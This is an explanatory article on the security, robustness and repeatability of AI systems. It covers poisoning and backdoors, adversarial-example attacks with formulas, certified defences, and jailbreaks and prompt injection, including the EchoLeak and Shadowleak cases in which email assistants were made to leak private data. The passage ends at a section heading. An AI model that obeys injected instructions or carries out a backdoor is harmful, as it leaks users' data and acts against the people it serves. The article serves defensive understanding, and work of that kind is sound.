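# Security, Robustness and Repeatability of AI Systems

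## What it means for an AI system to be robust, secure and repeatable

An AI system is robust if it keeps working when its inputs or surroundings are unusual. It is secure if it keeps working and protects confidential information when someone attacks it. A claim about how well it works is repeatable, in the broad sense, if it holds when someone measures again. Definitions vary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "robustness" to mean the ability to withstand attacks and excludes unintended failures. The European definition discussed below covers both attacks and unintended failures.

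Most of these AI systems use machine learning. A training program derives the rules for recognising a road sign or answering a question from examples, instead of a programmer writing them. This exposes the systems to attacks that ordinary software doesn't face. Anyone who can influence the examples, or find inputs they did not cover, may change what the system does without breaking into anything. Attackers can also target the servers a model runs on, as they can with ordinary software.

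### From training data to tools

A company might set up an assistant to answer its staff's questions about financial reports. The assistant uses a large language model (a model that produces text by predicting the next word or fragment of a word), which developers train on text collected in bulk, largely from the internet. One estimate that Vassilev and colleagues cite is that a model with 520 billion adjustable numbers needs 11 trillion fragments of text, and nobody reads all of it. Some publishers release datasets as lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy one of the listed domains and replace its content. This is a form of data poisoning, the planting of material in training data to change the trained model's behaviour. Training data can also be flawed by accident, when pages are out of date, labels are wrong or whole kinds of case are missing.

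In training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the data. An assistant is trained in stages, starting with pre-training on raw text, which gives the model its general abilities. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of answers that people have written, and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, partly so that it will refuse harmful requests. An attacker can join the people who supply those judgements, or tamper with the code, which often includes open-source libraries that the developers did not write. Ordinary bugs can also do damage during training. Chance can do slight damage too, because training involves random choices, so two runs of the same program may produce different models.

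Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, that determine the model's behaviour. The company in the example probably downloaded weights that another organisation released, or pays to use a model on that organisation's servers, instead of training its own. A downloaded file may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Vassilev and colleagues point to research in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning and even additional safety training. Weights that a developer keeps private may be stolen.

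Inference is running a trained model on an input to get an output. To attack a model at this stage, someone only needs to be able to send it inputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Against an image classifier, an attacker can use an adversarial example, which is an input altered slightly to make the model misclassify it. Other inputs are designed only to consume computing time and slow the service for other users. Staff may also, without meaning any harm, ask about something unlike anything in the training data. Researchers call a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use a distribution shift.

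Other software around the model adds standing instructions from the developer, fetches documents relevant to the question, and passes the answer on, sometimes to a program that acts on it. People call the system an agent if it can carry out several steps this way, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. The system is vulnerable because the developer's instructions, the user's question and the fetched documents all reach the model as one stream of text, so the model may treat a sentence in a supplier's report as an instruction. In an attack called prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. What the attacker gains depends on the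 system's tools. An assistant that can only answer questions may give a wrong figure, while one that can send email may send the accounts to a stranger. The same kind of failure can happen without an attacker, as when a search tool fetches last year's accounts and the model uses them to write a fluent but wrong answer.

Different organisations often handle these stages, and the one accountable to the user sees only the last. A flaw in one widely used model can also appear in every product other firms have built on it.

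### The four parts of the 2019 definition

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel that the European Commission appointed, put attacks and accidents under a single heading. It presented its guidelines on 8 April 2019, after a draft had drawn more than 500 comments. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) contain seven requirements, privacy, transparency and accountability among them. The one called "technical robustness and safety" has four parts. PANELFIT, a set of guidelines that relates them to EU data protection law, lists the four, and PANELFIT's *Checklist*, which adapts the expert group's own, gives an idea of the work each involves:

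- Resilience to attack and security. The operator works out which attacks the system is open to, from polluted data to attacks on physical infrastructure, and checks how it behaves in unexpected situations.
- A fallback plan and general safety. The operator decides beforehand what the system does when it cannot be relied on, such as switching to another procedure or asking a person before it proceeds. The operator also sets the thresholds that trigger the plan, and tests it.
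- Accuracy. The operator settles what level of accuracy the use demands, and by what definition, then measures it and considers what harm a wrong prediction would do.
- Reliability and reproducibility. The operator monitors whether the system is meeting its goals, and tests whether its results depend on particular conditions.

The expert group turned the guidelines, which were not binding, into a self-assessment list in July 2020. The EU later wrote requirements on robustness and cybersecurity into Article 15 of its AI Act. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) analyses these requirements.

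Security, robustness and repeatability belong together because they all affect whether a test score predicts how well a system will work in use. Suppose the finance assistant answers 95 of 100 test questions correctly. The company wants to infer that staff will get right answers about 95% of the time. That inference can fail if somebody plants text in a report, or if a new accounting standard makes staff's questions unlike those in the test. The score may also have been wrong from the start, because of a lucky run or a fault in the test, in which case a second team might measure 80. Even if the inference holds, about five answers in a hundred will be wrong, which is why the list also includes a fallback plan.

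### Who is attacking, and with what

Calling an AI system secure means little without specifying the attacker. Security engineers do this with a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals into four groups: making the system unavailable to others, making it produce wrong outputs of the attacker's choosing, extracting private information about the model or the people in its training data, and getting past the owner's restrictions on its use. The last goal matters mainly for generative systems, which produce text or images.

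Attackers with the same goal can have different access to the system. An attacker may control some of the training data, the documents that the system will fetch, or the weights, or may only be able to send queries. Attackers' knowledge of the system also ranges from almost nothing (a black-box attack) to everything (a white-box attack). Between these extremes, an attacker may know the model's design but not its weights, or have data similar to its training data.

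In practice, the most important difference in attackers' access is whether they hold the model's weights or can only send queries. An attacker with the weights can run the model privately and unmonitored, as often as their hardware allows. They can calculate how each small change to an input would shift the output, and use those calculations to move step by step towards an input that makes the model fail. They can also remove the model's refusals through further training. An attacker limited to queries has to work from the model's answers, which may or may not include confidence scores. The operator can log those queries, cap their number and close the account.

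An attacker who can only query a model can still benefit from methods that require access to a model's weights. Some attacks developed on a model with public weights also work on models that the attacker can only query. The attacker can also try model extraction, which means querying a model to copy its abilities or parameters, and then study the copy.

Few real attackers know everything about their target, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that testers assume full knowledge so that they can measure how a system performs against the worst adversary it could face. The same reasoning supports using adaptive attacks, which the tester designs or adjusts against the particular defence under test. Testing a defence only against attackers who don't know it exists gives little evidence of how it would perform against attackers who do.

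The usual measure in such tests is the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it as the fraction of attacks "judged successful" in eliciting behaviour that the developer does not want. The judge may be a person, another model, or a simple search for certain words in the answer. The rate therefore depends on the rule for what counts as success, the set of goals, the conditions of the test and the way of counting. For example, a tester might make ten attempts at each of 100 requests that a model should refuse. If 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, and they fall on 40 different requests, the attack success rate is 5% when counted by attempt and 40% when counted by request. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, which is one way these rates mislead people.

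### Why a good average is little protection

Accuracy is an average over test cases, and it is a good measure of performance in use when inputs follow much the same distribution as those cases. An attacker changes that distribution by looking for inputs that make the system fail and sending those.

Let *f* be the model, and let *x* be an input with right answer *y*, drawn at random from the test cases. Ordinary accuracy is the probability that *f*(*x*) = *y*. Let *S*(*x*) be the set of all versions of *x* that an attacker could submit without changing the right answer; for a photograph, these might be all the copies that look the same to a person. Accuracy under attack is the probability that *f*(*x*′) = *y* for every *x*′ in *S*(*x*). Since *x* is itself a member of *S*(*x*), accuracy under attack can never be higher than ordinary accuracy, but it can be much lower. Suppose that one in a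 thousand versions of every photograph fools the model. The model is then right 99.9% of the time on versions picked at random, but 0% of the time against an attacker who can always find a bad version. Its average accuracy over random versions is the same whether or not there is such an attacker, so the operator cannot use that average to tell which situation applies.

An attacker can make up for a lack of skill by trying many times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An operator who has measured a 1% failure rate and does not limit attempts should expect a patient attacker to succeed.

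In some parts of cryptography, designers can prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and that theorists have begun to prove limits on how well common defences can work. People mostly adopt a defence because it seemed to work in experiments, so the case for it depends on those experiments and on whether they give the same results when repeated.

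### Three ways to repeat a result

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes much of the research in computing, uses a different term for each kind of repetition. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* distinguishes the kinds by who does the work and whose "artifacts" (the programs, data and scripts behind a paper) they use. Suppose a team reports a new training method that raises a model's accuracy on a set of test images from 88% to 91%.

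The result is repeatable if the same team can rerun its own code on its own data and get 91% again. Some teams fail even at this, for example because they didn't record random choices or because a researcher ran the pieces of code in an interactive notebook out of order (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024, *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?*).

A result of 91% is reproducible if a different team gets the same figure using the original code and data. That rules out an error in the write-up or a dependence on one laboratory's computers, but not a mistake in the experiment. If some of the test images were also in the training data, the second team would reuse the flawed data and get the same inflated figure. Raff and colleagues also point out that a result can be strictly reproducible and still meaningless.

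A result is replicable if a different team writes its own program from the description in the paper, perhaps collects its own images, and again finds that the method helps. A successful replication is the best evidence of the three, since the new team shares none of the original team's bugs. A failed one is harder to interpret, because the method may not work or the paper may have left out something that mattered.

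A repeated experiment does not have to produce identical numbers. ACM took its definition of repeatability from metrology, the science of measurement, in which every result has a margin of error. The first version of ACM's badge rules, *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), requires a second result to agree with the first within a tolerance acceptable for that type of experiment, and the differences should not alter the paper's main claims. A second team that got 90.7% would have confirmed the finding, unless its baseline also scored 90.7%, because then the claimed improvement would be gone.

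Authors do not keep to these meanings, and for some years ACM used two of the words the other way round. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) records the decision to swap "reproduced" and "replicated" to match usage in other sciences. ACM did not alter documents that already carried badges, so "Results Replicated" on a paper from 2019 means that others confirmed the result using some of the authors' own material, while on a paper from 2021 it means that they used none.

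Other work uses these terms even more loosely. Edward Raff tried to re-create the results of 255 papers without using the original authors' code, which is replication in ACM's current terminology. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) calls it reproduction. When Raff and colleagues reviewed 101 papers presented as being about repeatability, reproducibility or replicability, they found that authors used the three words interchangeably. By their count, fewer than half of the papers dealt mainly with any of the three as ACM defines them. The largest group, about a fifth, was about how to tell which of two models is better.

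In an essay for the OECD, Gundersen objects that the prevailing definitions do not specify what a reproducibility experiment consists of. He asks whether it is enough to run the same code on the same data on a different computer. The answer is not obvious, because different hardware can round numbers differently, so the same program may give slightly different results.

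## Small changes to an input that cause a wrong answer

Adversarial examples are slightly altered inputs that make a model give a wrong answer. Researchers have studied them mostly in image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for classifiers designed to resist such attacks, lists an ordinary classifier for comparison. The ordinary classifier labels 94.78% of its test pictures correctly, but its accuracy falls to 0.00% when an attacker can raise or lower each pixel value by up to about 3% of the full range. A person would still recognise what the altered pictures show.

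### How tiny changes add up

The easiest case to follow is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. In this example, a positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". A picture has 10,000 values between 0 and 1, and the weights have an average absolute size of 0.01. An attacker who can change each value by 0.02 raises the values with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, so every change raises the score. The total increase is 0.02 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 2. A picture of a dog that scored −1.5 now scores 0.5, and the classifier calls it a cat.

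Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, changing each of the 10,000 inputs by 0.02 in a random direction typically moves the score by about 0.02 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. A classifier can therefore do well on grainy photographs and still fail when an attacker chooses the noise.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general rule that the score can move by up to ε*mn*, where *n* is the number of input values, *m* is the average absolute weight and ε is the largest change allowed to any one value. The more values an input has, the further an attacker can move the score within the same limit ε. The three researchers tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose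 to 99%. Changes of that size are visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

An ℓ∞ limit caps how much each value can change. Researchers usually state it in brightness steps, so 8/255 means 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. An ℓ2 limit instead caps the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It lets an attacker change a few values a lot or many values a little.

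### Following the gradient

A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, because it passes the input through many layers of calculation. An attacker who holds the network's weights can still work out which way to push each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here *x* is the original picture as a list of numbers, *y* is its right label, and θ is the model's weights. *J* is the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce; it is large when the model gives the right label a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓ *J* gives, for each input value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and ε sets the size of the change. *x*′ is the altered picture. Calculating the gradient takes one pass forwards and one backwards through the network, as an ordinary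 training step does.

Changing each pixel value by 0.25 (ε = 0.25) caused a neural network trained on handwritten digits to misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. A change of 0.007 to each value was enough to change the label that another network, GoogLeNet, gave to a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of pictures in 1,000 classes.

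One big step depends on the gradient at the original picture, which may be a poor guide further away. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used an iterated version, projected gradient descent, which takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient at each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

In this formula, *xᵗ* is the picture after *t* steps, α is the step size, and *L* is again the loss. The projection Π moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the range, and can repeat the attack from other starting points.

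Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of several pictures to find out whether the starting point mattered. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from these experiments that an attack using only gradients is unlikely to do much better than this one, but they accept that there may be isolated, more damaging changes that gradients do not lead to.

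### Why models have this weakness

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes can fool neural networks because the networks behave too much like the linear classifier above. Designers choose nearly linear components because they make networks easier to train. Researchers had first suspected that networks were too irregular, with small pockets of wrong answers scattered among the right ones. But when Goodfellow and colleagues altered an image of a digit by increasing amounts in the direction their method gives, the network's scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong answers covered a broad range instead of scattered pockets. They also tested a less linear kind of network, which responds strongly only near patterns it has learned. It still misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%.

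By 2016 the linear explanation was generally accepted, according to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) then tested its main assumption. Many networks are made of a large number of linear pieces joined together, and the paper introduces a way to find where one piece meets the next along a line between two inputs. If the linear explanation were literally true, a picture and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece. The paper refutes this literal claim by showing that there were many pieces between them, and more in the attack's direction than in random ones. However, the one-step attack only needs the signs of the gradient to remain a fair guide over a short distance, which can happen across many pieces if they slope in similar directions.

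In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that models learn patterns that do predict the label but that people do not use. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero, meaning it tends to point to the right label. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each picture. A non-robust feature is useful but fails under attack. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour robust features over non-robust ones.

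"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tests whether these small changes contain patterns that help classify normal pictures. The experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers altered each training picture very slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to another class, then changed its label to that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with pictures of dogs, for instance, labelled "cat". A new network trained on this set got 63.3% right on normal pictures with correct labels, where guessing would get 10%. In a harder version, every picture of a given class received the same wrong label, so what a person would see in the pictures pointed consistently to the wrong answer. A network trained on that version still got 43.7%, against 95.3% for one trained on the normal set. If the alterations had been meaningless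 quirks of the original classifier, a network trained on them should have learned nothing that worked on normal pictures.

In another experiment, they did the opposite and rebuilt the training pictures to keep only the features that an attack-resistant network used. They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, and it had good accuracy both on normal pictures and under attack. This is hard to explain if the linear design of networks is the whole cause, because the experiment changed the training data but not the training method.

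Ilyas and colleagues discuss some limits of their own work. Gabriel Goh found that a small part of the 63.3% could come from robust features that had leaked into the relabelled pictures. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that do not exploit non-robust features, so these features cannot be the only cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that the definition of "useful" is too narrow and proposes counting a feature as useful only if it helps across different ways of training a model.

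The two explanations are largely compatible. Near-linearity explains how thousands of changes too small to notice can add up to a large effect, and non-robust features explain why models respond to those particular changes. The relabelling experiment is the strongest piece of evidence because its result could easily have contradicted the features explanation.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

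Adversarial examples made using a public model often cause errors in a private one too, even if the two have different designs or were trained on different data.

Both explanations predict some transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits using a deep network and tested a simple linear classifier on them. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, which suggests that the deep network had learned something close to what the linear classifier had learned. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabelled pictures made with a sixth network. The sixth network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures, as one would expect if transfer comes from shared features.

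An attack made on one model is weaker when used against another, and how much weaker depends on how similar the two models are. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack, using a method described below. It classified 87.3% of normal pictures correctly, and 50.0% under a seven-step attack that used its own weights. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the attack was made on a separately trained copy with the same protection, and 86.0% when it was made on an unprotected copy. A model that does well against attacks made on other models may therefore still do badly against an attacker who has its weights.

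### Altering the object instead of the picture

An attacker who wants a car to misread a road sign usually has to alter the sign itself, with paint or stickers, because they cannot edit the pixels that reach the model. The car's camera photographs the sign from different distances and angles and in different light, so a pattern calculated for one photograph may not work in the next. Attackers therefore calculate a single pattern that raises the model's average loss over many simulated views of the sign.

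Attackers who alter physical objects don't need to keep the change invisible. A sticker can completely change a small part of a sign, and passers-by may take it for vandalism. A limit such as 8/255 on the change to each pixel does not describe this kind of attack, and a defence tested only against such limits may not help. Mądry and colleagues cite a 2016 attack on face recognition that used accessories worn by the attacker. Ilyas and colleagues cite a result in which rotating and shifting a picture was enough to fool a classifier.

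These results show that physical attacks are possible, but a success rate on single photographs is a poor estimate of the danger on a road. A vehicle may record the sign in dozens of frames and check it against a map, so the attacker has to defeat the whole system.

### Training on attacks

The most successful defence so far is adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples of its own training data. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a minimum-maximum problem:

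min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

*S* is the set of changes the attacker may make, and δ is one such change. The inner part finds the change that does most damage to the current model. The outer part looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even then. If the loss were close to zero for every allowed change, no attack within *S* could succeed. In practice training works through these steps:

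1. Take a batch of training pictures and move each to a random point within the allowed range.
2. Run projected gradient descent on each picture against the current model. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255.
3. Adjust the model's weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures, keeping the right labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch, making new attacks each time because the model has changed.

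Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so adding seven attack steps to each training step makes training take roughly eight times as much computation. The network also has to be larger. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks this way, some assigned every picture to the same class. One-step attacks take less computation but did not work as a substitute at this size of change, because the networks learned to resist those attacks and still failed against projected gradient descent.

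Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on normal pictures. Their large CIFAR-10 network got 95.2% of them right after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Under a 20-step attack, the adversarially trained network got 45.8% right. RobustBench later tested the published network with a stronger set of attacks and measured a similar 44.04%. Later attacks have broken many other published defences, and several on the RobustBench list scored below 2%.

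### The best results so far

RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, three of which use gradients. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool. Using the same attacks for every model makes the scores comparable, but a defence might resist these four and fail against others. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, therefore invites outside tests with adaptive attacks. A score is best read as an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the worst possible change of the same size to the input.

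*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 models on the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. The table gives the most robust model for each test as of July 2026. All four models date from 2024, the year of the leaderboard's newest entries.

| Pictures | Largest change | Accuracy under attack | Same model, normal pictures | Best ordinary model, normal pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
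| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

Accuracy under attack has improved slowly. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the best result rose from about 66% in late 2020 to about 75% four years later. An attacker can still get a wrong answer on about a quarter of these small images, although ordinary models classify almost all of them correctly when there is no attack.

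Some of the gap in ordinary accuracy exists because the best ordinary models use newer or larger designs. When Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary one of the same design, the average gap was 8.5 points. It was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ limit, but many of those comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one.

Researchers still dispute whether making a model robust must reduce its ordinary accuracy. A model that stops using non-robust features loses real information, which suggests that it must also lose some accuracy. But Ilyas and colleagues also describe an artificial task on which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, though only adversarial training finds it. On ImageNet, the average ordinary accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024, so the loss has at least been shrinking.

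Whether an operator should choose a robust model over an ordinary one depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. If the best ordinary ImageNet model gets every attacked picture wrong, the best robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when attacks make up more than about 16% of inputs. Few systems face that many attacks, so a robust model is usually justified only if an attack does much more harm than an ordinary error.

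Resistance to attack also does not mean that a model categorizes images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reaches this conclusion from a study of 21 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers.

### Certificates from random noise

Testing cannot prove that adversarial training has made a classifier robust, because an untried attack may still work. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a method that provides a guarantee instead. The method builds a smoothed classifier *g* from any classifier *f*. To classify a picture *x*, *g* makes many copies of it, adds random noise to each copy, uses *f* to label them, and returns the most common label. The noise added to each pixel value is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

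The procedure that produces a certificate has four stages:

1. Train *f* on pictures with the same kind of noise, since otherwise it would label noisy copies badly.
2. Label 100 noisy copies of *x* and take the most common class as the candidate answer.
3. Label another 100,000 noisy copies, and from the share that get the candidate class calculate *p*, a cautious lower estimate of the true probability of that class.
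4. If *p* is above one half, return the class and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise give no answer.

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, with a share *p* of the area under the curve to its left. For *p* = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. No change to the picture with an ℓ2 size below 1.16 can alter *g*'s answer, whatever method the attacker uses.

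When an attacker moves the picture by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. In their proof, Cohen and colleagues consider every classifier *f* that gives the candidate class with probability *p* at *x*, and find the one for which the move would lower that probability the most. It has a straight boundary at right angles to δ. Even for that classifier, the probability of the candidate class is still Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 size of the change. In the example, a change of size 0.5 lowers the probability from 99% to about 91% at worst. A change of size 1.16 could lower it to 50%, and another class could win. The proof does not depend on how *f* works inside, so it applies to networks of any size.

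On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer for 49% of test pictures at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. More noise allows larger radii but makes pictures harder to recognise, so ordinary accuracy was 67% for the classifier used at 0.5 and 44% for the one used at 3.0. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds on their hardware. Prediction without certification, using 100 noisy copies, took 0.15 seconds, but *g* then gave no answer for 12% of pictures.

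The certificate leaves out a good deal:

- It guarantees that the answer will stay the same, not that the answer is right.
- It is statistical. In these experiments there was up to a 0.1% chance that a stated radius was too large.
- It does not rule out a refusal to answer. An attacker can choose a change inside the radius that makes the vote so close that *g* often abstains.
- It covers only changes below the stated ℓ2 size, which excludes most stickers and rotations.

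An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.16 spread evenly over them allows a change of less than one brightness step per value. The attacker in RobustBench's ImageNet test may change every value by up to four steps, for a total ℓ2 size of up to about 6.1, so a certificate with a radius of 1.16 does not cover that attacker.

### Language models that read images

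Many language models now accept pictures. A component called a vision encoder turns each picture into lists of numbers, which the language model processes alongside the words of the question. An attacker can use a gradient attack on the picture because pixel values, unlike words, can be adjusted by tiny amounts. These adjustments can affect everything the model writes about the picture.

Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that models using the original version of CLIP, a widely used encoder, were severely vulnerable to changes of 8/255. Two earlier hardened versions of CLIP gave only limited protection. The encoders that protected the language model best had undergone large-scale adversarial training with pictures and text together; scaling up training on pictures alone mattered less. In another test, an attacker who knew the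 model's weights designed pictures to make it produce toxic text. Models with hardened encoders produced much less toxic text at every strength of attack.

The makers of commercial models keep their weights private, so attacks on those models depend on transfer. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) describes an attack that used ALBEF, an openly available model, to prepare altered pictures and text, then gave them to other models, including GPT-5, Claude-4.5 and Gemini-2.0. Both open and closed models showed poor robustness. Because the attack changed both the pictures and the text, the result does not isolate the effect of the pictures.

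More attacks on closed models followed later in the year, including *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) and *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026). But whether an attack transfers may depend on the attacker's goal. *One Attack to Fool Them All* cites a paper that reports failures to find picture-based jailbreaks that transfer from one image-reading model to another. It may be easier to get a model to misdescribe a picture than to write something it was trained to refuse, because a wrong description needs only a change in the encoder's output, while a jailbreak also has to overcome the language model's training.

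## Jailbreaks and prompt injection in language models

A language model receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any fetched material as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Special marker tokens usually show where each part begins, and developers train the model to give the system prompt more weight than a web page. But the model puts all tokens, including the markers, through the same calculations, so this extra weight is a learned tendency that the architecture does not enforce.

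Jailbreaks and prompt injection both exploit the fact that a language model has no separate channel for commands. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes an official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who explains that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. For language models, Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he knew of no reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one piece of text while safely applying them to another.

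### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, while in prompt injection the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. A filter against jailbreaks can search for dangerous subject matter, such as a recipe for a nerve agent, which is dangerous whoever asks for it. Detecting prompt injection requires knowing where the words came from, because "Forward the latest invoice to this address" is a normal request from the user but an attack if it comes from a stranger's email. A single stream of tokens does not reliably preserve that information. A jailbreaker also sees each refusal and can rephrase, whereas someone who plants an injection may never see the victim's screen, although they can often practise on their own copy of the product.

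Researchers do not all use the terms this way. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls prompt injection "direct" when the user supplies the instructions and "indirect" when they arrive in outside material. Some published results on prompt injection are therefore about users attacking an application and give little evidence about attacks by third parties.

### How an email assistant leaks private data

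Suppose an assistant can search a user's mailbox and send messages. A theft takes three steps:

1. The assistant reads untrusted text. A stranger sends the user an email containing an instruction to find a certain contract and pass it on. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, that instruction enters the model's token stream.
2. Private data is within reach. The model follows the instruction and searches the mailbox, which brings the contract into the same stream.
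3. An outgoing channel is open. The assistant emails the contract to the stranger.

Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three conditions stops the theft. If the assistant never reads mail from strangers, it does not receive the attacker's instruction. If it can see only the message it is summarising, it cannot access the contract. If it can only show text to the user, it cannot send the contract to anyone else.

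Each removal also takes away something people want from an email assistant. The third is difficult because an assistant that cannot send email may still be able to leak data. An app that loads a picture from the internet sends a request to the picture's host, and the address in that request can contain data. Even if data theft is blocked, an injected instruction could still make the assistant delete messages or write a false summary.

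### EchoLeak

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. Copilot met all three conditions: it read email from outside the organisation, it could open the employee's internal messages and files, and its answers could cause the employee's app to contact an outside server. An attacker only had to send an email and wait until the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve that email. Copilot then put internal data into its answer in a form that the app transmitted without the employee clicking anything.

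Microsoft already used a classifier to check for injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a browser rule to limit which sites the app could contact. The Aim Security researchers who found the flaw got past all three. They built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers did not need to act, and the details became public on 11 June. According to Reddy and Gujral, the changes included stripping some kinds of link and image from incoming mail, and reportedly an option to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. Those measures narrow the first and third conditions.

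Microsoft reported no known use of the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system, but it was researchers who did this. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw of this kind in Copilot, from February 2024. That attack also began with an email, though the victim had to click a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

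Researchers later demonstrated a similar attack, Shadowleak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool for users who had connected it to Gmail. The attack worked every time in controlled tests. It sent the stolen data from the service's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might not have detected the theft.

### Training models to rank instructions

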